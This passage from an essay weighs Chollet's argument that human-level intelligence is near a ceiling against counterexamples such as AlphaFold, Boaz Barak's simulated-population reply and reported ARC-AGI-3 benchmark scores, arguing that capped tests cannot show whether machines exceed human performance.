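Towell thinks our small working memory leaves us in this position. We can write 500 variables in a notebook, but we still have to think about their relationships a few at a time. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on how their many parts interact. Scientists with supercomputers had worked on this problem for decades. AlphaFold shows that machines can find patterns people miss, but it isn't strong evidence against Chollet's bound. It learned from a large collection of known protein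 structures, so its success may come more from data and memory than from efficient learning.

Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but says people can mostly get these from external tools. Like Deutsch's similar argument, this does not rule out machines getting far ahead through speed and numbers. Boaz Barak argued in reply to Chollet's 2017 essay that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

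AI has also caught up on the kind of test that Chollet introduced. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. We can't tell from the higher score whether there is room above human performance, because 100% is the maximum. A system that could barely solve these environments would get the same score as one that could solve much harder ones. To tell them apart, we would need a test without a maximum score, such as one that measures how few examples a learner needs as the rules get more complicated.
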